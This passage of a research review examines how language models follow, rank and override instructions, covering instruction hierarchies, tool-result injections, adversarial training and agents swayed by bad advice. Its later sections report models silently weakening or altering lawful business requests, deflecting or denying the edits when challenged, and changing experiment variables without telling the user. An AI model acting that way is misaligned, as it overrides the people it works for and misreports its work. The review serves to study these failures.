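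The content of the instruction mattered too. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to repeat "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" 87% of the time, but followed the opposite instructions only 6% of the time. It is especially hard for an instruction to override a pattern that matches what the model tends to write anyway.

As a possible remedy, Camassa and Shiller warned six models that the earlier replies were not their own and that they should take care to follow the instruction. In the "USA" test, Gemma 3 12B's compliance rose from 14% to 54%, GPT-5.2's from 73% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 37% to 46%. (These runs used different sampling settings, so the figures don't match the table.) Llama 3.3's fell from 100% to 52%. The researchers attributed this drop to noise, but it is large for a test with 15 trials at each conversation length. The warning also mentions the competing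 answer, which might have made the model more likely to give it. Across the six models, the average gain of 8 points was not statistically significant.

Asking a model to predict its answer beforehand is also unreliable. This raised GPT-5.2's compliance from 10% to 33% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 41% to 14%. The predictions could also be far off. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but did so 93% of the time.

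Reasoning helped both models the researchers tested it on. On fixed answers, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 64% of the time with reasoning and 10% or 17% without it (the paper gives both figures). On varied answers, reasoning raised its rate from 57% to 92%. Hermes 4 70B rose from 2% to 68% on fixed answers and from 4% to 60% on varied ones. But Hermes sometimes failed to follow the instruction even with reasoning. In one case, its reasoning was that the earlier "EU" answers were mistakes and the response should be "USA", but it still answered "EU". In another, its reasoning was that a user who had asked for Russian must have wanted French, because all the earlier replies were in French.

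The simplest fix for the manager is to start a new conversation for each report, or to delete the faulty summaries before continuing. Sample summaries in the prompt need the same care, since an example that names a customer contradicts the rule beneath it. An agent can't always start afresh, because it can still see its earlier work. Each function without the comment is a precedent for the next, which might explain why McMillan's agents followed the comment rule less often as a session went on, though he didn't test that explanation.

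### The task itself

A model that has to solve a hard problem may neglect how the user wants the answer written. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added one to three verifiable constraints to each of 420 maths problems, which ranged from primary school exercises to competition questions. A constraint might ban commas, require lowercase or specify the closing sentence. They tested 23 open reasoning models with up to 70 billion parameters. The best at following the constraints, Qwen3-14B, met all of them on 50.7% of the problems and met 67.1% of the individual constraints.

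Compliance was highest on the easiest problems and fell as the reasoning got longer. Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the final answer. Harder problems may also need longer answers, which give a model more chances to use a comma. Reasoning length seems to be part of the cause, because compliance improved when the researchers limited it, although fewer solutions were then correct.

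These results are compatible with the gains from reasoning that Camassa and Shiller found, because their questions were trivial and a model could use its reasoning on the conflict between the instruction and the pattern. In the maths test, the problem took up most of the reasoning. Fu and colleagues also compared models before and after training for reasoning, and found that the training reduced compliance on two general benchmarks. This differs from switching reasoning on in a finished model. All the models they tested are now old, and none were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

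Adding constraints also lowered the share of correct solutions for 21 of the 23 models. Qwen3-14B fell from 71.4% to 64.3%, and a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 59.8% to 36.4%. Some of these constraints, such as requiring the answer to be in Chinese, make a solution harder to write.

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, removed that difficulty by using constraints the model had already met. For problems a model had solved, they took five features of its correct answer, such as its length, style or the absence of some word, and added them to the prompt as requirements. They measured the share of these problems the model still solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of 21 models, at 96.7% for maths, 92.6% for code and 85.0% for questions that require combining several facts. GLM-Z1-32B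 still solved only 38.2% of its code problems.

In one failure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add up how many crabs three people had. The constraints required at least 18 sentences, a clear step-by-step style, a particular method and no use of the word "metal". Claude correctly worked out that the three had 40, 36 and 46 crabs, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122. It then went through a verification step without noticing the error.

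The headline figures overstate the harm, because any change to a prompt can turn some successes into failures. As a control, Qi and colleagues lengthened the maths problems without adding requirements, and six models still solved between 92.6% and 97.9% of them. With the constraints, the same models solved between 86.5% and 91.3%, so the constraints themselves lowered the scores by about 3 to 8 points. They report no such control for Claude, whose loss of 3.3 points in maths could come entirely from the longer prompt.

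Some failures in code also have a simpler cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to include "close" in the name of a function or variable and, as a person might have done, added it to the function name that the prompt had specified. The code inside the function was correct, but a test that calls the function by its original name can't find it.

### When more attention hurts

Qi and colleagues also measured attention in seven models as they solved maths problems. In the last four layers, attention to the constraints was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened towards the end of the answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that boosting attention to an instruction helps.

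However, Guardieiro and colleagues mostly measured whether the answer obeyed the instruction, while Qi and colleagues measured whether it solved the problem. Attention weights add up to 1, so weight that goes to "write at least 18 sentences" can't go to the three numbers the model has to add. More attention to the instruction can therefore improve compliance and damage the solution in the same answer.

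Guardieiro and colleagues' theory predicts such damage when the boost is too strong, and their experiments show it in SpotLight, an earlier method that forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction. With a moderate minimum, Llama 3 8B answered "How do you define art?" in a suitably sad tone, but with a higher one it wrote only about its sadness and never mentioned art. On factual questions, SpotLight lowered accuracy from 62.5% to 58.0%, while Guardieiro and colleagues' gentler boost left it unchanged.

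Unlike that intervention, Qi and colleagues' result is a correlation. The constraints may have distracted the models, but a model that had already lost track of the problem might also turn back to the constraints because it had nothing better to use. The researchers' score also divides by the constraints' share of all the text so far, which shrinks as an answer grows. If the failed answers were longer, that could produce some of the gap. To find out whether attention to the constraints causes the failures, someone would have to raise and lower it on the same maths problems and count the correct solutions.

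A developer who can't adjust attention might try stating priorities in the prompt. Qi and colleagues tested a template with instructions to get the solution right first and meet the constraints second. Compared with the ordinary prompt, it changed the six models' results by −1.2 to +2.8 points. Leaving out constraints that don't matter is more promising.

### A positive form of "name no customer"

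Common advice on prompting is to say what to do instead of what to avoid. The manager might write, "Refer to each affected company only as 'a customer'." This gives the model words to use in place of the name, and "only" also rules out descriptions such as "our largest client in Leeds".

The best evidence on current models comes from *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which used McMillan's comment rule in 86 coding tasks. One version of the rule required the agent to add the comment to every function it added or changed, and another prohibited it from adding or changing a function without the comment. A session passed only if every function complied.

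| Model | Direct order | Prohibition | Order starting with "If" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 70.7% | 64.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 17.3% | 35.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The difference between a direct order and a prohibition is very large for Claude Sonnet 5 and not statistically significant for Claude Opus 5. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each style, so the problem may be the particular prohibition they used rather than prohibitions in general. Adding a reason to the direct order lowered Sonnet's compliance to 49.4% but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 20.4%, so wording that works for one model may not work for another.

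Negative wording isn't always worse. When Zhan and colleagues asked for an exact number of words, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" worked about as well as the plain instruction (50.1% and 49.5%). When they asked six models to use a given keyword exactly once, compliance was 77.4% with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with an "avoid" version. With "avoid", most answers left the keyword out, as if the models had been told not to use it. The test counted that as a failure, but the manager wants a word left out.

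Both experiments asked models to include something, so they are indirect evidence about a ban on names. Rana suggests rewording bans as positive instructions but didn't test this. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) comes closer to the manager's problem. It describes models that simulate a person with a given attitude to risk, and that attitude spills over into answers about other things. An instruction that said where the attitude applied and what to do elsewhere reduced the spillover more than a bare prohibition did. The paper points out that a prohibition gives the model no alternative to write. Even the better instruction failed in two of five cases on one of the tasks.

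It is therefore reasonable to give the model a substitute for the name, although there is no direct evidence that the manager's new sentence works better than the old one. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends positive targets for matters of quality and prohibitions for hard boundaries, such as not exposing private data. A customer's name is such a boundary, so the manager could keep "Name no customer" after the new sentence. The tutorial's recommendation is guidance rather than a test result, but following it adds only three words to the prompt.

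The manager can compare the wordings on old reports, though fifty reports may be too few. If 2% of summaries name a customer, a test of fifty has a 36% chance of finding none (0.98^50).

Removing the competing names from the report would be more reliable. A program with the customer list can replace "Northgate Ltd" with "Customer A" before the model reads the report. The model then has no customer name to copy, even where a sentence seems to need one. The program can still miss a misspelled or abbreviated name, so the finished summary needs a name search as well.

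## Which instruction wins when several sources disagree

A customer's name in the incident report can make a model break the manager's ban, although the name isn't an instruction. The competing text can also be an instruction that someone else wrote. Suppose the manager's company turns the summaries into an internal tool. A developer writes the system prompt, employees type requests, and the tool loads a style guide from a file. The developer asks for British dates, the style guide specifies American ones, and an employee wants the answer in French. When two instructions conflict, the model can follow only one, and whoever wrote the other sees only that the model ignored it.

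### A ranking of sources

An instruction hierarchy ranks sources of instructions to determine which prevails in a conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, which ranked system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. OpenAI has since added a developer message between the system and user messages, and reserves the system message for its own rules. Many other models have a system prompt but no separate developer message.

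Guo and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. It begins with B₀, the set of all possible answers, and goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of answers that source i would accept, then

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if that leaves at least one answer
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

British dates and French are compatible, so the employee gets a French summary with British dates. No summary can also follow the style guide's rule for American dates, so the procedure skips the style guide. Read literally, the procedure skips the whole guide, even the rules that conflict with nothing.

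In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) has models judge each instruction separately. An instruction loses if it conflicts with one from a higher source or with a later message from a source of the same rank. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher source grants it. For example, if the developer writes "follow the attached style guide", the guide's rules have authority.

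### Fifty words or full detail

Suppose the developer's system prompt limits every summary to 50 words, and an employee writes, "Explain this outage in full detail." Under the hierarchy, the developer outranks the employee, so the answer has at most 50 words. If the most recent instruction wins, the employee gets a full account. A model could also try to infer why the developer set the limit, and its answer would then depend on that reason.

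| Origin of the 50-word limit | Hierarchy | Recency | Inferred purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer needs the text to fit a phone notification | 50 words | Full detail | 50 words |
| The developer assumed that most readers want something short | 50 words | Full detail | Full detail |
| The employee set it earlier in the same chat | Full detail | Full detail | Full detail |

In OpenAI's ranking, a developer's instruction overrides a user's request that conflicts with either its wording or its implied intent. In one example in the Model Spec, a developer has told the model only that it provides recipes and culinary advice. If a user asks for sports news, the model should decline, although no rule mentions sports. Inferring the purpose of a developer's rule can therefore extend the rule as well as relax it.

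In the 50-word case, the model cannot distinguish the first two rows if the system prompt gives only the number.

### Position, role and label

Unlike a user's message, a system prompt comes first, has a different role set by special markers, and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, kept the wording of conflicting instructions fixed and changed only how they reached the model. In one of their 1,080 scenarios, the model has to write data, and five sources each specify a different style for the field names, such as `camelCase` or `snake_case`. The sources are an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note saved from an earlier session.

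The researchers tested 14 open models, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and used a program to score almost 1.9 million replies. Their percentages count only replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions.

The effect of order depended on whether the two conflicting lines were in the same message. When they were, the first line won 72.4 to 94.7% of the time, depending on the model, compared with only 23.0 to 62.7% when they were in separate messages.

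The families of models also treated the operator's policy differently:

| Family | Later line wins between user, tool and note | Operator's policy, sent first, beats a later line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

In the 50-word case, the Qwen models would probably give full detail, and the gpt-oss models would more often stay within 50 words. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank developers above users, which fits the result, but the two model families also differ in other ways. The gpt-oss models frequently followed neither instruction. With those replies included, Laddha and colleagues found that the larger gpt-oss model obeyed the operator's policy 51.0% of the time and the smaller one 34.6%.

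To separate the effect of a message's role from that of its label, the researchers sent the policy either as a real system message or as a user message labelled "Operator policy for this deployment". In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, the policy won less often as a real system message on every model, by 6.4 to 48.8 percentage points. These models' chat formats list the available tools in the system message, and placing the policy right beside that list may have weakened it, so the result doesn't mean developers should move their rules into user messages. The loss didn't appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools, and there the real system role helped gpt-oss by 11 to 14 points.

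Almost no replies mentioned the conflict. In two-way conflicts, a search for typical phrases found a mention of the conflict, or hedging about it, in at most 2.9% of replies.

Most instructions in these tests were a single line, and all the models were open. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) included closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Across 32 configurations, compliance with the higher-ranked instruction ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. It averaged 84.6% when a system prompt conflicted with a user and 69.6% when a user's task conflicted with text in a tool result. Without a conflict, the models passed more than 96% of comparable tests, so most failures came from the conflict itself.

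Models were especially likely to follow a conflicting instruction from a tool result when it was about format. They kept to the system prompt's format rules over a user's conflicting request 84.5% of the time, but resisted format instructions in tool results only 49.8% of the time. For example, a model asked to summarise an email may switch languages because the email asks for replies in another language. Some models never made this mistake, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test with a tool result.

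Stating the priority in the system prompt often helps. Using a shared set of scenarios, McCauley and colleagues found that average compliance rose from 78.3% with a plain rule to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Compliance fell to 85.0% when they added a scripted refusal as well, partly because the model then had to produce the script to pass. A developer who wants the 50-word limit to be firm could therefore add "even if the user asks for more".

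### Noticing, deciding and carrying out

In the 50-word case, a model may give a full-detail answer because it overlooked the limit, decided that the employee's request outranked the limit, or decided to obey the limit and then wrote too much. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used the reasoning text of three models to tell these causes apart. Another model read the reasoning and assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong.

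One study tested models on 541 cases in which the system prompt and the user gave conflicting instructions about things like capital letters, bullet points and word counts, with zero, four or eight unrelated exchanges between the two instructions. Models generally failed more often as the number of exchanges grew, and the causes of failure changed. When Qwen3.6-35B failed with no exchanges in between, it had mostly noticed both instructions but resolved the conflict wrongly. With more exchanges, it increasingly overlooked the system prompt's rule. Gemma 4 31B shifted in the same direction but failed much less often. In separate tests about keeping information confidential, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, it had mostly made the right decision but didn't carry it out.

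These categories are approximate because reasoning text is an imperfect record of how a model reaches its answer. Another experiment supports the idea that models can recognise conflicts they fail to act on. The system prompt told Gemma to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. With one exchange in between, Gemma kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight exchanges it never did. Yet when asked directly whether the request conflicted with an earlier instruction, or whether a finished answer broke one, Gemma was almost always right.

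A developer can use this ability by having the model make a separate check. In one version, a second copy of the model looks for conflicts while the first writes the answer. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again. In the other, the model reviews its finished draft and rewrites it if necessary. This delays every answer, but it can catch cases where the model made the right decision and then wrote the wrong thing. For each model, the better of the two checks removed 81 to 99% of the failures on format conflicts.

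*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, by Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), shows why the last step needs its own category. It distinguishes goals, such as "summarise this", from constraints, such as "in three bullets", and studies conflicts between two goals. For example, the system message might say to put the user's message inside XML tags, while the user's message says to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct answer is the user's message inside tags, with its capitalisation unchanged.

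Before any special training, six models produced exactly the right output in 9.7% to 55.0% of cases. A breakdown for five of the models suggests that widespread disregard for the hierarchy doesn't explain these results. The last two columns are the researchers' failure counts divided by their 9,544 test pairs.

| Model | Exactly the system's task | Exactly the user's task | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
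| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.7% | About 0% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8% | 1–2% | 79% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 42.3% | 23% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.9% | Under 1% | 48% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55.0% | About 0% | 45% |

Only Gemma often did what the user asked instead. The other models mostly chose the right task but made mistakes in carrying it out, and such mistakes accounted for 97.5% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures. Many of the tasks involve manipulating text letter by letter, such as reversing it or applying a cipher, and a single wrong character counts as a failure. For Nemotron, almost a third of the failures were requests that didn't go through. The low scores therefore mainly reflect poor execution, which a clearer statement of whose instructions take priority would do little to fix.

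### Training a model to follow the ranking

To teach a model the hierarchy, developers need many examples of conflicting instructions where the correct answer is known. Each training task in *IH-Challenge*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, has a high-ranking instruction, a short program that checks whether an answer obeys it, and a blank slot for a lower-ranking message. The high-ranking instruction might require valid JSON in one task and the word "kiwi" in another. A second model writes a message meant to make the model being trained break the rule, tests it and revises it. The model being trained then answers several times, and training makes answers that pass the check more likely.

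Guo and colleagues kept the rules easy to follow so that a model would fail mostly because it prioritized the wrong instruction. They also included harmless requests that look forbidden, because a model can pass many conflict tests by refusing everything. When they left these requests out, the model's score on tests for unnecessary refusal fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

The training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Many of those tests involve deliberate attacks, but the model also improved on general conversations with conflicting instructions. Its score rose from 84% to 95% on conflicts between system and user instructions and from 83% to 95% on conflicts between developer and user instructions, but stayed at 86% on conflicts between system and developer instructions.

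The model also became slightly worse at ordinary chat. On typical ChatGPT questions, evaluators preferred its answers to those of an older model, o1, 71% of the time before training and 66% after. A measure of how much users like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues call these regressions slight, but most conversations contain no conflict, so a small loss in ordinary chat could affect more people than a large gain in handling conflicts.

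Chen and colleagues trained two small models on their pairs of goals, raising the probability of the correct output relative to the one the user's instruction would produce, and then tested them on other kinds of conflict from realistic tasks. They divided each score by the model's score on comparable tasks without a conflict. This ratio rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. Average performance on tasks without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. Training on artificial text puzzles helped with realistic conflicts, perhaps because it teaches a model to treat a lower-ranking message as material to work on.

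### Contradictions the author didn't notice

Ranking sources doesn't help when the same person writes two conflicting instructions in one message. OpenAI's guide to prompting GPT-5 warns that contradictions can harm GPT-5 more than other models, because it uses reasoning tokens trying to reconcile the instructions instead of picking one at random.

The guide's example is a prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One rule forbids booking without the patient's recorded consent, but another requires the assistant to give urgent cases the earliest slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also requires the assistant to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but to direct patients to call 911 immediately in an emergency. Each rule is sensible by itself, and they conflict only in urgent cases.

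For the first contradiction, OpenAI tells the assistant to book after informing the patient. This is an improvement, but informing someone isn't the same as getting their consent, so a model may still find a conflict. OpenAI resolves the second contradiction by telling the assistant to skip the lookup in an emergency. It reports that the two changes made GPT-5's reasoning much more efficient, but gives no figures.

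The manager's prompt could contain a similar conflict. "At most 50 words" and "list every affected system" are compatible until an outage affects thirty systems. To find such conflicts before deployment, a developer can check each pair of rules for an input on which no answer could satisfy both. Twenty rules make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, too many for most people to check carefully but easy for a model. Gemma's accuracy at spotting the English–French conflict is encouraging, though that conflict was far more obvious than the one in the manager's prompt. Checking pairs also misses conflicts among three rules, such as a word limit, a list of systems and a paragraph on refunds, when any two could be satisfied together.

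The developer can then run the prompt on the difficult inputs and see which rule the model follows. OpenAI also suggests asking GPT-5 which phrases to add or delete, and offers a prompt optimiser that helps identify contradictions. Several early users found contradictions when they reviewed their prompts.

The safest way to fix two conflicting rules is to delete one or write the exception into it. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, the second of two conflicting lines in a system message won only 10.8 to 36.2% of the time, so the common habit of adding a correction at the end is unreliable. A manager who adds "up to 80 words is fine" below "at most 50 words" may keep getting 50-word summaries. McMillan found no effect from a contradictory rule in a second file, so a contradiction may not always do harm, but deleting the old line has no downside.

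### When the ranking defeats a reasonable request

A hierarchy can produce a bad answer even if the model applies it perfectly. Kariyappa and Suh's language test counts a reply in French as a failure, even though a user who reads only French would need one. The developer may have written "answer only in English" without thinking of such users, but the rule still overrides their request, which is legitimate and harms nobody. One view is that a capable model should work out what everyone wants and ignore the rule when it serves no purpose.

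OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) replies that the model usually lacks the information to do this. It has only the current conversation, which rarely includes the user's full situation or what will happen to the answer. The English rule may exist because the company's staff have to check every reply and none of them reads French. Written rules also make a model's behaviour predictable and let people argue about a rule openly instead of leaving each decision to the model. OpenAI tries to keep the fixed rules few and to make most of its guidance a default that developers or users can change.

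This is a good argument against letting a model override developers whenever it sees no reason for a rule, but a less convincing defence of the rules themselves. In the Model Spec, OpenAI trusts that developers who restrict users too much will lose out to competitors, but an employee can't choose a different internal tool. Users also need to know that a rule has overridden their request before they can complain or look elsewhere, and the models in Laddha and colleagues' tests almost never mentioned this.

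Developers can prevent much of the problem by stating which of their rules users may change. OpenAI does this in a prompt for a coding agent, which lets the user's instructions override the coding guidelines. For the summaries, the developer could write "at most 50 words unless the user asks for more". If the limit is firm, the developer could instead write, "Never exceed 50 words, because the text appears in a phone notification. If the user wants more detail, say where to find the full report."

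## Following the letter, guessing the purpose and overriding the request

Even clear instructions from one person may not match what that person wanted. Programmers met this problem long before language models. In the late 1960s, Warren Teitelman added a feature called Do What I Mean, or DWIM, to a version of the programming language Lisp. When a program stopped at an unknown name, DWIM looked for a known name with a similar spelling and used that instead. According to the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, Teitelman had designed DWIM to correct his own typing mistakes, so it often miscorrected other people's.

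The Jargon File also describes an accident at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where Teitelman had added DWIM to the program that handled typed commands. A colleague entered a command to delete old backup files. There were none, so DWIM treated the command as a request to delete all files and began deleting them. He lost about half a dozen before he could stop it.

A language model has the same choice. Suppose the manager asks for a summary saying that the outage lasted two hours, but the times in the incident report are three hours apart. A model that writes "two hours" is complying literally, while one that writes "three hours" has inferred a purpose, assuming that the manager wanted the right duration and misremembered it. Suppose the manager also writes, "Leave out refunds, because the legal department hasn't decided yet." If the model mentions refunds anyway, because a finance director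 ought to know, it has substituted its own judgement for the manager's.

An inference is a guess at what the user wants, and it may be wrong. A substitution goes against what the user wants, though the resulting summary might be better. Either one silently overrides the request if the model doesn't mention the change. An observer can't easily tell the two apart, because one manager may welcome an edit that another considers interference.

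### Agents that follow bad advice

People often ask for help with a solution they have already chosen, when describing the problem would serve them better. Programmers call this the XY problem, because the person asks about X but needs Y. For example, a driver might ask for a louder car stereo because the engine has started to rattle. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such mistakes.

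The Google DeepMind researchers took tasks from six existing benchmarks and added a misleading suggestion to each, such as "I think the issue is in...". For five of the benchmarks, a model with access to the correct solution wrote the suggestions. The task stayed the same, so an agent could ignore the suggestion and still do everything the user had asked. The table shows scores out of 100 on two of the benchmarks.

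| Model | Customer service, original | With bad advice | Command-line tasks, original | With bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2 | 79.2 | 67.9 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4 | 67.2 | 67.4 | 53.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6 | 53.8 | 68.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.8 | 65.8 | 67.4 | 36.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost almost half its score on the command-line tasks, the largest drop in the study. Comparisons between companies are less certain on these tasks, because each Gemini model received its own suggestions, while Claude and GPT-5.5 received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash. A model's own suggestions may influence it more. The customer-service suggestions came from rules that human experts wrote for all the models, and Claude lost the least on those tasks too.

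These agents treated the user's opinion as a fact or an order, so strictly speaking their mistake was not being too literal. Wu and colleagues had a model sort the cases of compliance by cause. The most common cause by far was accepting the suggestion without examining it, which accounted for 53.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's cases and 89.3% of GPT-5.5's. Claude Opus 4.8 complied while expressing doubts in 19.0% of its cases, more often than any other model.

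Agents that can test their work recover from some bad advice. In one experiment, researchers told agents to always follow the misleading suggestion, but the agents still solved 50.2 to 60.6% of a set of coding tasks because they ran the tests and corrected themselves. A model summarizing an outage report has no such tests to run. If the manager writes "I think the database upgrade caused this" and the report lists an expired certificate as the cause, the model can find the error only by comparing the manager's claim with the report.

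A model that notices an error also needs to tell the user. In the customer-service conversations, the agents recognised the problem in their reasoning text 92.1% of the time on average. Yet in 23.0 to 33.8% of the conversations where a Gemini model had recognised it, the model never told the customer. This is the reverse of a silent override, since the model does what the user said without mentioning its disagreement.

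Wu and colleagues tried two kinds of warning on the Gemini models. A general warning about XY problems reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on the command-line tasks from 46.7% to 18.3% of its original score and eliminated Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss. It did little on the coding tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss went from 10.9% to 11.1%. A warning that named the specific bad suggestion removed most of the losses, but a developer who could write that warning would already know the answer.

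Another experiment made the customer insist on the bad idea until the agent explained what was wrong with it, which in most cases lowered scores only slightly further. Telling the agent to expect insistence and defend its reasoning had a much larger effect. On airline requests with an insistent customer, it cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss from 53.3% to 15.6%. So the models could explain themselves better than they did by default.

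Every suggestion in *XYEval*'s main tests was wrong. In ordinary use, a user who says "I think the fault is in this file" is often right, and an agent that distrusted all such remarks would waste time on problems somebody had already solved. The tests therefore measure the harm from believing bad advice but not the benefit of believing good advice. In both cases, it is sensible for the agent to check the suggestion before building on it.

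### False premises inside a task

A request can presuppose a disputed claim, as in "Write a notice explaining that social media causes teenage depression." A model might question this claim in conversation, but *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) found that models question claims less when they are part of a task.

They wrote 349 claims and had models produce 32 prompts about each, some of which took the claim for granted while others doubted it. Some prompts asked a question and others assigned a task. Two judge models then estimated how likely each prompt made the claim sound, v, and how likely each reply made it sound, c. For each claim and each tested model, the researchers fitted a line:

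log(c / (1 − c)) = α + β × log(v / (1 − v))

The Pander Score is the average slope β times 100. A score of 0 means the user's apparent belief makes no difference to the reply, and a score of 100 means the reply shifts as much as that belief does.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score on tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
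| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

A score of 16 means that if Gemini 3.7 Flash would rate a claim 50% likely for a user who seems undecided, it would rate the claim about 59% likely for a user who seems 90% sure. With a score of 65, it would rate the claim about 81% likely. All 18 models in the study scored higher on tasks than in conversation.

A model is often right to accept a user's premise. Botas and colleagues give the example of a user who wants talking points to defend school uniforms in a debate. Nobody expects the model to argue the other side first. But if a doctor writes that a patient's symptoms clearly indicate no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge, a model that reads the symptoms differently should say so. Botas and colleagues kept only the tasks for which two judge models were at least 90% certain that the truth of the claim mattered.

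The exact scores depend on the judges. With GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge, every model's score on tasks was 6 to 34 points higher than with Gemini 3 Flash. The ranking of models barely changed, and the rise from conversation to tasks is too large and too consistent to come from one unusual judge.

A model can question a premise and still do the work. One task asked for a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic. Grok 4.6 repeated the number and endorsed it, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with a number that published research supports. The Pander Score rewards that correction whether or not the model mentions it, because the judges rate only how strongly the reply supports the claim. A user who asked for the original number might see an unannounced change as overriding the request.

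### Changes nobody mentioned

AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, counted how often models weakened or altered a request without flagging it. He gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy or updating an internal programming interface, for a total of 2,175 runs. By his standard, a model should write what the user asked for or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft.

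Claude Opus 5.5 did this on 42.8% of the prompts and Claude Fable 5.2 on 29.7%. The other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The highest of these were Gemini 4 Neon, at 13.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 12.4%, and the remaining eleven averaged about 4.5%. Counting only completed answers raises the two Claude models' rates to 46.3% and 35.8%, which implies that roughly 11 of Opus's answers and 25 of Fable's were missing.

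The overrides were concentrated in sensitive areas. The two Claude models changed 70.8% of legal requests, compared with 19.9% for the other models, and 66.7% of a group of personnel requests, compared with 5.1%. They also changed 65.4% of healthcare operations requests and the same share of financial management requests. Because the 145 prompts were spread over 12 areas, each of these Claude percentages is based on only about two dozen answers, but chance can't plausibly explain the overall gap.

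AlShikh's method of judging the answers could explain part of it. His figures come from the paper's abstract, which doesn't specify whether people or a model did the judging, how they decided that a change weakened a request, or how often two judges agreed. These details matter because many edits are borderline. Suppose a company asks for a policy of deducting the cost of unreturned equipment from an employee's final pay, which is legal only in some places, and a model adds "where the law permits". A strict judge would count the addition as an override, while a lenient one would consider it ordinary drafting.

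The added phrase is defensible, and the company's lawyer might have insisted on it. Failing to mention it is harder to defend, because the company may believe its policy is unconditional. Similarly, a model may be right that a 90-day payment term is harsh on a small supplier, but both sides negotiated and agreed to it, so a draft that softens it misstates the agreement. The seriousness of AlShikh's result depends heavily on how many of his cases resemble the first example and how many resemble the second.

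AlShikh also has a commercial interest in the subject. He co-founded Writer, which sells AI systems to businesses and develops its own models, so the company competes with Anthropic for the customers who would send such requests. This is a good reason for someone without a stake to rerun the prompts and publish the judgements, but not a reason to dismiss a gap this large.

AlShikh challenged the Claude models about 65 of the overrides over four turns. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted to substituting its own judgement, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. The admissions are weaker evidence than they look. Drew Breunig, who writes about building software with language models, observes in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model will almost always apologise to an annoyed user, even after doing good work. To interpret the 75.4%, AlShikh would need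 to accuse the models of changing requests they had carried out faithfully, and count how often they falsely admitted to it.

Breunig thinks silent changes come instead from a mixture of eagerness to follow instructions and training to get on with the work. When he ran experiments with Claude, an offhand remark or a question he meant to save for later would lead the model to change several variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and rerun the experiment. He had similar trouble with GPT and GLM models. Written rules, including one to freeze the variables and change one thing at a time, largely fixed the problem.

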